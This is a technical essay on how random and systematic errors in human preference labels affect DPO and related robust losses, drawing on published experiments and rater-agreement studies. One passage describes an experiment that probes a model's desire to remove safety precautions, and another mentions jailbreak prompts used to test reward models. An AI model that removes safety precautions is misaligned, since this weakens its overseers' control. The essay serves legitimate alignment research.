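Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it, so wrong labels alone are no reason to ignore errors. Suppose 90 percent of competent judges prefer one response to another, and 20 percent of the labels then flip at random. Liang and colleagues proved that the share of labels favoring a response becomes P + (1 − 2P)η, where P is the share before the flips and η is the flip rate. The better response's share therefore falls to 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 74 percent, and its margin above 50 percent shrinks from 40 points to 24. Every other preference shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2η, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the ranking stays right at any noise rate below 50 percent.

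Noise could still change what such a model writes. With clean labels and β = 0.1, 90 percent agreement shifts the log-ratio of the two responses by about 22, as in the earlier example. Flipping 20 percent of the labels reduces the shift to about 10. If the reference model's log-ratio favored the worse response by 15, DPO would reverse that preference with the clean labels but not with the noisy ones.

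### What flips cost when data are limited

In a finite dataset, chance can overturn a weak preference more easily than a strong one. Suppose a dataset has only five labels for a rare kind of request, and 90 percent of judges would prefer the better response. With no flips, the majority of the five labels favors the worse response less than 1 percent of the time. At a noise rate of 20 percent, this happens about 11 percent of the time. With fifty labels, the risk is negligible in both cases.

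Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved how the cost grows for rDPO, the loss that makes random flips cancel on average. If training adjusts only the weights on d fixed features, the error in those weights after n pairs is at most on the order of

1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

This bound is 1.25 times the bound for DPO on clean labels when 10 percent of the labels are wrong, 1.7 times at 20 percent, 2.5 times at 30 percent and 5 times at 40 percent. The proof assumes that ε is the true noise rate and that the reference model's responses vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature. When training adjusts the whole network, the bound has an extra term that more data doesn't remove. The bound is only an upper limit on rDPO's error, so it doesn't estimate how badly ordinary DPO does on the same labels.

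*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes the ordinary losses: DPO's logistic loss, IPO's squared loss and SLiC's hinge loss. It assumes prompts fall into two clusters that call for opposite answers. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new prompts stays close to zero until the noise rate ε is nearly one half, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as 1/√N with the number of training pairs N. If the clusters are loose, N has to grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same rate as in the rDPO analysis.

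The theory covers only the early part of training, before the loss has moved far from its starting value. Margins are still small then, so every loss acts much like the unhinged loss, and random flips shrink the average gradient without changing its direction. This would explain why short runs tolerate a lot of noise. The theory can't predict when ignoring errors beats emphasizing them, because the losses still behave almost alike at that stage.

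Im and Li tested the prediction with Llama-3.1-8B and two sets of statements that Anthropic had written to probe a model's inclinations. One set was about willingness to make "acausal trades", which are deals between agents that can't communicate, and the other was about desire to remove safety precautions. The distance between the model's average internal representations of the two answers was 18.3 for the first set and 5.1 for the second. Accuracy withstood more noise on acausal trades than on safety precautions. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the answers further on both sets and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model did worse. Two behaviors are too few to conclude that safety distinctions are generally more fragile, but they show that a noise rate that is harmless for one distinction can be harmful for another.

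Label errors do more harm when training makes repeated passes over the data. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the model's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. With the original labels, the model's win rate rose from 49.0 percent after one pass to 53.6 percent after two. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, it was 42.4 percent after one pass and fell to 39.2 percent after three. Memorization can't fully explain the harm, because flipping the labels had already lowered the win rate by 6.6 points after one pass, more than the 3.2 points lost over the next two.

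### When to doubt a label

The calculation behind UDPO's weight in the previous section also shows when a contradicted label is probably wrong. Suppose a model believes with probability p that the labeled loser is really the better response. Either the model is right and the label is flipped, with a probability of p · η, or the model is wrong and the label is correct, with a probability of (1 − p)(1 − η). By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the label is wrong is therefore

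pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

If the noise rate is η and a model contradicts a label with confidence p, the label is more likely wrong than right exactly when p is greater than 1 − η. The model therefore has to be more than 90 percent confident when η = 0.1, but only more than 70 percent confident when η = 0.3. At 80 percent confidence, the probability that the label is wrong is 31 percent in the first case and 63 percent in the second.

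The rule assumes that the model's belief is calibrated, meaning that responses it gives an 80 percent chance of being better are better 80 percent of the time. It also assumes that the belief doesn't depend on the label in question.

Even a label that is probably wrong carries some information, and the UDPO weight measures how much. At the break-even margin, a misranked pair has the same weight as a pair on which the model is undecided, meaning one with a margin of zero. A misranked pair should get more weight than an undecided one before the break-even margin and less beyond it. The weight is largest halfway between zero and the break-even margin.

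| Noise rate | Break-even confidence | Break-even margin | Largest weight, relative to an undecided pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | −4.6 | 1.67 |
| 5% | 95% | −2.9 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 90% | −2.2 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 80% | −1.4 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 70% | −0.85 | 1.04 |
| 40% | 60% | −0.41 | 1.01 |

In theory, no single noise rate marks the point where ignoring errors starts to help. The rate determines how strongly a model must disagree with a label before the disagreement suggests that the label is wrong. When 1 percent of labels are wrong, emphasizing errors helps at nearly every margin the model is likely to reach. At 30 percent, emphasis gains almost nothing at any margin, and training should start discounting a label as soon as the model clearly disagrees with it.

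The margins in the table apply only if σ(m) is the probability the model assigns to one response being better than the other. A model trained with DPO on noisy data instead learns to predict the labels, including the flipped ones. Even for a pair that every judge would decide the same way, its ideal confidence is only 1 − η, so it would never exceed the break-even confidence, which is also 1 − η. Restating the rule in terms of the noisy labels lowers the break-even confidence from 90 to 82 percent at η = 0.1, and from 70 to 58 percent at η = 0.3.

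### Where the rule breaks down

The most dangerous failure comes when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the noise rate η is 0.1 and a model contradicts 1,000 labels with 95 percent confidence. If it is calibrated on these pairs, about 680 of the labels are wrong, and ignoring all 1,000 is a reasonable tradeoff. But calibration is usually an average over many kinds of request. On some unusual kind of dangerous request, the model might be right only 30 percent of the time when it is 95 percent confident. Then only about 45 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and ignoring them all discards about 955 valid corrections.

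Discounting labels based on the model's own margins can also make the model overconfident. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) propose a method that keeps a pair at full weight unless the model's margin contradicts its label by more than a set amount. They point out that margins grow as training sharpens the model, and that reducing the weight of contradicted pairs makes them grow further. With a fixed cutoff, the method would flag more labels as training continued, even if the noise rate stayed the same. To prevent this, they divide each margin by the typical spread of margins across the dataset before applying the cutoff.

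Once the model has trained on a label, its belief is no longer independent of that label. After several passes, the model may have memorized a flipped label, in which case the margin is positive and the rule would not flag the label as suspect.

A flipped label is hard to detect when the two responses are nearly tied, though it also does less harm than a flip on a pair with a clear winner. Luo and colleagues calculated the error rate of the best possible test for a flip, assuming that the tester knows the true margin m and that the label is equally likely to be flipped or not. The error rate is 1/(1 + e^|m|), which is 27 percent at a margin of 1 and 12 percent at a margin of 2.

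### What happened when researchers flipped labels

Wu and colleagues flipped up to 40 percent of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several losses. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs that the trained model ranked the same way as the labels. Dr. DPO had the best accuracy at every noise rate. At its default setting, it discounts misranked pairs much as the sigmoid loss does.

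| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63 | 64.37 | 66.22 |
| 10% | 62.27 | 62.72 | 65.38 |
| 20% | 61.28 | 62.53 | 64.19 |
| 30% | 58.54 | 60.56 | 62.65 |
| 40% | 55.23 | 57.11 | 58.83 |

These results don't show a break-even point. Dr. DPO already led DPO by 2.6 points with the original labels, and its lead stayed between 2.9 and 4.1 points after the flips. Most of its advantage therefore can't come from resisting the flips that Wu and colleagues added. They attribute the lead on the original data to labels that were already wrong.

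This explanation is plausible, and it changes how to read the whole experiment. If a fraction η₀ of the original labels is wrong and the experimenters flip a fraction η₁ at random, the total noise rate is

η₀ + η₁ − 2η₀η₁

The last term accounts for new flips that correct old errors. If a fifth of the original labels were wrong, the five rows of the table would correspond to actual noise rates of 20, 26, 32, 38 and 44 percent, so the experiment would not have tested the low rates at which emphasis should do best. Errors in the test labels would also have made every gap in accuracy look smaller than it was.

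Other results fit this reading. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained on the original HH-RLHF labels and set rDPO's assumed noise rate to 10 percent. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate by 51.2 percent over the model's starting point, compared with 45.8 percent for DPO and 39.2 percent for cDPO. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 10 to 30 percent of the labels, and their method still had a higher win rate than DPO trained without the added flips. The flips are unlikely to have helped, so either the original labels also contained errors or the method has some benefit unrelated to noise.

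### Signs of a crossover

The experiments by Liang and colleagues contain a crossover, but the clearest one is for rDPO, which doesn't ignore individual errors. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on three datasets and had GPT-4 judge the responses. The table gives the difference in win rate between rDPO and DPO, in percentage points.

| Model and data | Original labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
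|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | −3.6 | −1.7 | +0.6 |
| Mistral, Alpaca Comparison | −1.4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Mistral, TL;DR | −0.6 | −2.4 | +3.0 |
| Llama-2, UltraFeedback | −2.7 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama-2, Alpaca Comparison | −1.3 | +4.1 | +5.2 |
| Llama-2, TL;DR | −2.0 | +6.6 | +10.8 |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much alone, but rDPO trailed in all six cases with the original labels and led in all six with 40 percent of them flipped. With 20 percent flipped, it still trailed with Mistral but led with Llama-2, so the noise rate at which rDPO starts to do better seems to depend on the model as well as the data.

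The full ROPO method beat DPO in every setting of the same comparison, including with the original labels. Its lead on TL;DR with Llama-2 grew from 22 points to 44. But the full method also filters and replaces pairs, so we can't attribute these gains to its loss alone.

Only the ablation described in the previous section, with Mistral on UltraFeedback, tests the loss alone. ROPO's loss trailed DPO by 1.4 points with the original labels, but led by 1.4 points with 20 percent of labels flipped and by 3.7 with 40 percent flipped. A straight line between the first two gaps crosses zero at about 10 percent of added flips, which is the closest these experiments come to measuring the noise rate at which discounting errors starts to help. This estimate is very rough because the models in the first comparison were mismatched and each of the first two gaps is only about the size of its standard error.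 Only the gap at 40 percent is reasonably convincing.

### A crossover that may not be real

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* reports a much sharper crossover. It introduced DPO-PRO, the method that guards against errors in the preference probabilities by limiting the model's confidence. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model learned from 9,500 pairs to write reward functions for a simulated public health program, which had to decide whom its workers should call. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the new reward functions led to better decisions than the reward functions in the training data did.

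| Noise parameter α | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| 0.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 63.9 |

Plain DPO went from a wide win to a wide loss when noise was added. However, DPO-PRO's win rate rose by almost 29 points, and Dr. DPO's by almost 15. Robustness can limit how much a method loses from noise, but it doesn't explain such large gains. Differences between individual runs, or in how the judge treated them, seem more likely to have caused them.

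The noise parameter α also means something different here. Each pair has a soft score, the estimated probability that one response is better, and α is the weight used to mix in one minus that score. At α = 0.3, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.66. The better response is still favored in every pair, so DPO-PRO, which trains on the scores, receives weaker preferences instead of flipped labels.

The crossover doesn't recur in the same paper's results on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, a smaller model. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, Dr. DPO was slightly ahead of DPO without added noise (44.9 percent against 43.8) and further ahead at α = 0.3 (38.8 against 36.2). All three DPO-PRO settings were behind DPO at both noise levels. When a reward model does the scoring, both DPO and Dr. DPO are ahead of DPO-PRO at α = 0.3 in the published numbers, which contradicts the statement in the text that DPO-PRO beats the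 other methods at every noise level under that scoring.

DPO-PRO came out ahead at α = 0.6, which the paper calls high noise. At that value, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.42, so the majority preference on every pair is reversed, and a method does well by learning less from its data. Dr. DPO came last, as expected of a loss that assumes most labels are correct.

### Can there be too much noise to ignore errors?

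A model can discount wrong labels only if it has learned enough from the correct ones to recognize the errors, and this gets harder as the noise rate rises. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) tested this in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* with PACMR-DPO, a method that trains a small second network to set each preference pair's weight. The second network gets no clean labels. It is trained to make the language model judge a pair the same way after software has translated the prompt into Chinese and back.

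Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one pass on noisy versions of TL;DR and HH-RLHF. GPT-5.1 then compared each method's responses with DPO's on 800 prompts. For HH-RLHF, the table gives each method's win rate against DPO minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

| Method | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | −33.6 | −23.3 | −11.4 |
| cDPO | −20.8 | −20.9 | −9.3 |
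| rDPO | +25.3 | +32.5 | +22.1 |
| Dr. DPO | +40.1 | +44.0 | +23.6 |
| PACMR-DPO | +44.9 | +60.8 | +24.0 |

The two methods that set a separate weight for each pair had their largest lead over DPO at 30 percent noise. The lead then shrank sharply, probably because the learned weights barely differed between correct and flipped pairs. At 20 percent noise, PACMR-DPO gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.54 and flipped pairs 0.39, but at 40 percent the averages were 0.52 and 0.50. On TL;DR, the averages were still 0.56 and 0.41 at 40 percent noise, and the method's lead over DPO held up.

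This makes it plausible that ignoring errors helps most at moderate noise rates, at least when the model sees the data only once. But the evidence is mixed, since Dr. DPO's lead shrank only slightly in Wu and colleagues' experiment when the noise rate rose from 30 to 40 percent, and the lead of ROPO's loss over DPO grew as the noise rate rose to 40 percent.

One of the control experiments also supports the earlier argument that Dr. DPO is the sigmoid loss in another form. Qu and colleagues replaced the learned weight with a fixed weight of σ(m) on the DPO loss. If the gradient calculation treats that weight as a constant, the total weight on the gradient is σ(m) · σ(−m), the same as for the sigmoid loss. On TL;DR, this version beat DPO on 55.0, 61.5 and 49.4 percent of prompts at the three noise rates. Dr. DPO, trained separately, beat DPO on 55.4, 60.9 and 49.6 percent.

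The results for IPO are harder to reconcile. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, IPO's accuracy on HH-RLHF was on average 3.8 percent higher than DPO's. In Qu and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset, judges preferred DPO by up to 34 points. The models and measures differ, but a reversal this large suggests that at least one of the two teams used poor settings for IPO, whose squared loss responds differently to β. DPO's settings could also have been poor in any of these comparisons. If its β or learning rate suits clean data better than noisy data, some of the apparent benefit of a robust loss could come from better settings.

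All of these experiments also used random noise, the kind that the robust losses assume. To locate the break-even rate, an experiment would need labels that are nearly all correct to begin with, small steps in the noise rate and separate tuning for each loss. Im and Li came closest, since their labels started out cleaner than those in HH-RLHF and they raised the noise rate five points at a time. But they compared only DPO, IPO and SLiC, none of which gives less weight to a pair when the model disagrees with it more strongly.

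## How noisy is human feedback, and are its errors random?

The experiments in the previous section randomly flipped some labels in datasets that already contained an unknown number of errors. Preference datasets don't record which labels are wrong, so researchers usually measure how often two people, or the same person asked twice, agree about the same pair. Estimating the error rate from agreement requires assumptions that often fail.

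### How often raters agree

People don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance. Differences in values between people can't explain the inconsistency, because each person was compared only with themselves. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

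*TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80 percent agreement between different people on 300 samples, and cites 60 to 75 percent for earlier work. Pairs of language models agreed on more than 90 percent of the samples, but that doesn't mean the models were more accurate, because similar models can make the same mistakes. Liang and colleagues found agreement of 57 to 76 percent among various human and model judges on summaries of Reddit posts.

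Papers on larger datasets often report weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between two raters' scores to the average expected if their scores were paired at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Dataset | What the figure covers | Weighted kappa |
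|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Preferences, all annotations | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Preferences derived from scores, all annotations | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness scores before quality checks | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness scores after quality checks | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Preferences after filtering | 0.890 |

The highest figure, a kappa of 0.890, is weak evidence of how often people agree because it was calculated after the most divergent judgments were removed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five judgments of each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed each annotation, and kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706. That rise could mean that reviewers corrected mistakes or that they moved unusual but sincere judgments closer to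 the norm.

Comparisons between raters and experts are rarer. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 104 people rate the safety of 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. The majority disagreed with a trust and safety expert on 34 percent of the conversations. In 30 percent, only the expert considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4 percent, only the majority did. These rates don't carry over to ordinary data, where users aren't usually trying to provoke the chatbot. But random mistakes can't explain them, because if each of 104 raters independently erred 30 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 conversations. The majority and the expert must have been applying different standards.

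### From disagreement to error

Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two raters each miss it with probability η, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, so the disagreement rate D is

D = 2η(1 − η)

Solving for the error rate gives

η = [1 − √(1 − 2D)] / 2

| Disagreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 32% | 20% |
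| 40% | 28% |

Liang and colleagues inferred from their agreement figures that about 25 to 45 percent of labels were noisy, but the formula gives 14 to 31 percent.

However, the formula assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that half of the pairs are so easy that nobody errs, and the other half so hard that raters guess. Two raters will still disagree on 25 percent of all pairs, but each will be wrong on 25 percent of them, not 15. If raters err independently and are right at least half the time on every pair, the average error rate lies between the formula's value and the disagreement rate, which it reaches in this example, so Liang and colleagues' reading is better understood as an upper bound.

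Whether voting helps also depends on how errors are spread across pairs. If every label has an independent 15 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three raters is wrong only 6 percent of the time. If raters guess on half the pairs and label the rest correctly, the majority is still wrong 25 percent of the time. So two datasets with identical agreement could have very different noise rates after voting, and would then need different losses under the break-even rule.

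Both calculations fail if raters share a misconception, because they then agree on a wrong answer. They also fail if no right answer exists. If 85 percent of people sincerely prefer one response and 15 percent prefer the other, two people chosen at random will disagree roughly a quarter of the time, even though neither has made an error.

### Why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because someone was careless, the responses are nearly equal, the instructions were unclear, or people want different things. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, also distinguishes systematic from random variation, since a model can learn only the systematic kind.

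*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four raters each. Raters disagreed about which response was better, with at least one of them holding a strong preference, on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. The MultiPref figure can be that high even if each rater errs much less often, because any of the four can disagree with the others. If each rater independently erred 12 percent of the time, about 40 percent of pairs would have at least one dissenter. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions on only 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

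The researchers then read samples of the divergent pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
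| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. But explanations like these, which rely on intuition instead of defined criteria, are hard to test.

 

Almost any two answers differ in length, so a disagreement can seem to be about length when it happened because someone clicked without reading. The three researchers who assigned causes to the disagreements agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.59. People in the repeat test changed their own answers about a third of the time, which differences in taste between raters can't explain.

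Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some raters have no preference to report. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The paper examines 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. It attributes 25 to the rater having no real preference, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to misreading and 1 to a real but unsettled view. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common each problem is overall.

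The wording of a request also affects how people rate it. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 281 pairs of scores from PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings. In each pair, the same person had scored two versions of one request, and in 16.7 percent of pairs the scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater scored the harmfulness of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 under one phrasing and 0 under another.

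The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues think unstable judgments are biased toward permissiveness. Part of the gap in scores may be arithmetic, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will automatically look consistent. Either way, random noise is a poor description of these ratings, and discarding inconsistent raters could change what a model learns to refuse.

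### Safety judgments across groups

In one DICES conversation, a user says "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. There is an obvious reason for the difference, so it would be a mistake to call the Black raters' judgments noise.

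Across 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of raters' race or ethnicity alone once they held other characteristics constant. Combinations of ethnicity and gender mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were less likely. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated differently composed rater pools for generated images. Pools of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that other groups had marked safe.

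Even so, a rater's background predicts any single judgment poorly. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 percent of the variance in scores, or 7 percent when the model allowed traits to interact. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27 percent. Raters also disagreed more about prompts of middling to high harm than about benign ones, so the rate of disagreement depends on the content.

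### Flips that depend on the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), a loss for this kind of instance-dependent noise. FA-DPO assumes that a rater first forms a judgment according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that something then flips the label with a probability ε that differs from pair to pair. The loss is otherwise the same as UDPO's, so the weight is still how much the label should change the model's prediction.

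At a margin of −2, a pair with ε = 0.05 gets a weight of 0.60, and a pair with ε = 0.3 gets 0.12. At ε = 0.7 the weight is −0.06, so training pushes slightly against the label. The same disagreement can therefore lead to a large correction, a small one or a reversal, depending on how error-prone that kind of pair seems to be.

A small logistic model estimates ε from the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the language model, and the size of the margin. Xu and colleagues first train the logistic model in a warm-up period, then alternate between updating it and updating the language model.

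To test the method, Xu and colleagues flipped up to 40 percent of the labels in UltraFeedback and in HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with a clearer gap between the responses. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs ranked correctly, and the win rate is against the model before preference training. With 40 percent flipped, the results were:

| Model and data | DPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
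|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.87 | 70.77 | 64.35 | 69.80 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.63 | 98.83 | 26.85 | 78.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 64.96 | 78.87 | 56.10 | 68.50 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.05 | 78.49 | 35.35 | 59.00 |

It was possible to recover nearly perfect accuracy with 40 percent of the labels wrong only because these errors were easy to predict. The experimenters generated them with another logistic model that used the same kinds of features, flipping every pair that scored above a cutoff. Human mistakes are unlikely to be so predictable. Without added flips, FA-DPO raised Pythia's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.22 to 73.05 percent, but its win rate was 66.85 percent, compared with 67.00 percent for DPO. The experiments therefore show that modeling the structure of errors helps a great deal when that structure is known, but they don't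 show how much of it a developer could find in real labels.

The features also limit which errors the method can represent. They include how much two responses differ in length but not which one is longer, so FA-DPO can learn that raters often err when lengths differ, but not that they favor the longer response. If people disagree about a topic because their values differ, a flip model with suitable features could learn to treat that topic as error-prone and discount the labels on it.

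### When a minority looks like noise

That last problem affects every robust loss. Suppose 20 percent of the labels on some kind of request go against the rest. They might be random flips, or they might come from a fifth of the raters who consistently hold another view. If the dataset doesn't record who gave each label, the two cases can look identical, and a loss that discounts the contrary labels will do so in both. The minority may even be right. On the 34 percent of DICES conversations where the majority disagreed with the expert, such a loss would have discounted any raters who agreed with the expert.

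Ordinary preference training isn't neutral between raters either. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a label but isn't visible to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They proved that with unlimited data and comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs of responses, a reward model trained with the logistic loss ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons a response wins against the alternatives.

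Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Response A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each rival, so its average win rate is 60 percent. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its average is 70 percent. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can reject an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

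A robust loss would reverse this result. The sigmoid loss is lowest on these data when the scores follow the majority on every pair, which puts A first. The 40 percent who consistently put A last then have no effect on the ranking. This isn't necessarily worse, since B won only because C was in the comparison. But a developer who switched losses to remove labeling errors would also change whose preferences decide the outcome, probably without noticing.

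Borda count has its own problem with minorities, because comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. If mentioning them takes 1 unit of value from each high-income student and gives 20 to each low-income student, it is better on average even when only a fifth of students have low incomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average value.

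One reply is to have the reward model predict a range of views instead of a single score. In a version that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested, each response gets a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 0.5, a contrary label should appear about once in 430 judgments. If both are 2, it should appear about one time in four. The model can then favor A on average without treating every vote for B as a mistake.

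The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response to 25.1 percent of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response did worse, at 32.1 percent, when the researchers ranked responses by the average of the range. Ranking by the first percentile of the range, a pessimistic estimate, lowered the rate to 13.4 percent. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. The range was useful because the researchers had decided to be cautious where judgments conflict.

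Contested pairs are hard to detect from an ordinary reward model's margin, the gap between its scores for the two responses. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs on which raters strongly disagreed with uncontested pairs. The contested pair had the smaller margin only 40 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that predict a distribution did better, at 55 to 65 percent, but were still unreliable. A loss that uses only the margin is therefore unlikely to distinguish controversial labels from uncontroversial ones.

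Another approach is to record which rater gave each label and learn how each person judges. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of their harm scores. This requires many labels per person and, ideally, several people judging the same items. HelpSteer2 would be poorly suited because its roughly 1,000 annotators rarely saw the same samples. Knowing who disagrees also doesn't determine what the model should do. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even a method designed for diverse raters can choose one acceptable answer and discard the others.

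### How to measure the structure of errors

Developers can separate raters' inconsistency from stable differences between raters by having the same rater label a pair of responses twice and having different raters label the same pair. Let p be the probability that a particular rater picks response A from the pair. That rater's two labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Labels from two different raters chosen at random disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p over all raters. Subtracting the average self-disagreement from the disagreement between raters gives twice the variance of p, which measures how much raters differ from one another.

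If 20 percent of labels are flipped at random, a rater who labels the same item twice will give different answers 32 percent of the time, and two raters will disagree with each other equally often. If instead 20 percent of raters consistently hold the opposite view, two raters will still disagree 32 percent of the time, but no rater will disagree with themselves. Agreement between raters, the figure that most datasets publish, therefore can't be used to tell these two cases apart.

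The repeat test works only if people don't remember their first answer, so a few days should pass between the two judgments. Swapping the order of the responses or rewording the prompt can show whether raters are reacting to the presentation. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items to keep costs down. A few hundred repeats would be enough for a rough estimate. With 300 repeats and 25 percent disagreement, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Repetition can't detect a rater who consistently misunderstands the instructions, because someone who thinks "helpful" means "reassuring" may apply that wrong criterion both times.

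Expert relabeling can catch that kind of error. The experts should judge a random sample without seeing the original labels, and the developer should count errors in each direction separately. A single error rate of 34 percent would have hidden the most important fact about DICES, that the crowd was far more likely to miss a problem than to report one the expert didn't see. Experts disagree too. In a set of image ratings described in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), an average of 4.09 out of five experts gave the same rating. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that some preferences remained ill-defined even with structured instructions and human verification. For such pairs, it makes more sense to record the disagreement than to force a single label.

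Relabeling everything is too expensive, so a developer can use a model to find labels that may need rechecking. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) sorted five public datasets by topic and checked their labels with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with only 70 to 80 percent of the labels. It agreed more often in the fifth, which contains only code, perhaps because mistakes in code are easier to recognize.

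The reward model makes mistakes too, so the rate at which it disagrees with the labels isn't the rate at which the labels are wrong. If labels are wrong with probability η and the reward model is independently wrong with probability ρ, they disagree with probability η + ρ − 2ηρ. A disagreement rate of 25 percent implies that about 14 percent of labels are wrong if the reward model errs 15 percent of the time, and that none are wrong if it errs 25 percent of the time. The reward model is more useful for comparing topics, provided that human reviewers then examine those with unusual disagreement rates.

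Reviewers should also sample a minimum number of pairs from each topic, because a random sample will include few pairs from rare topics. If 2 percent of the pairs concern self-harm and 40 percent of their labels are wrong, those errors add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall noise rate.

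## What if the errors in feedback are systematic or planted?

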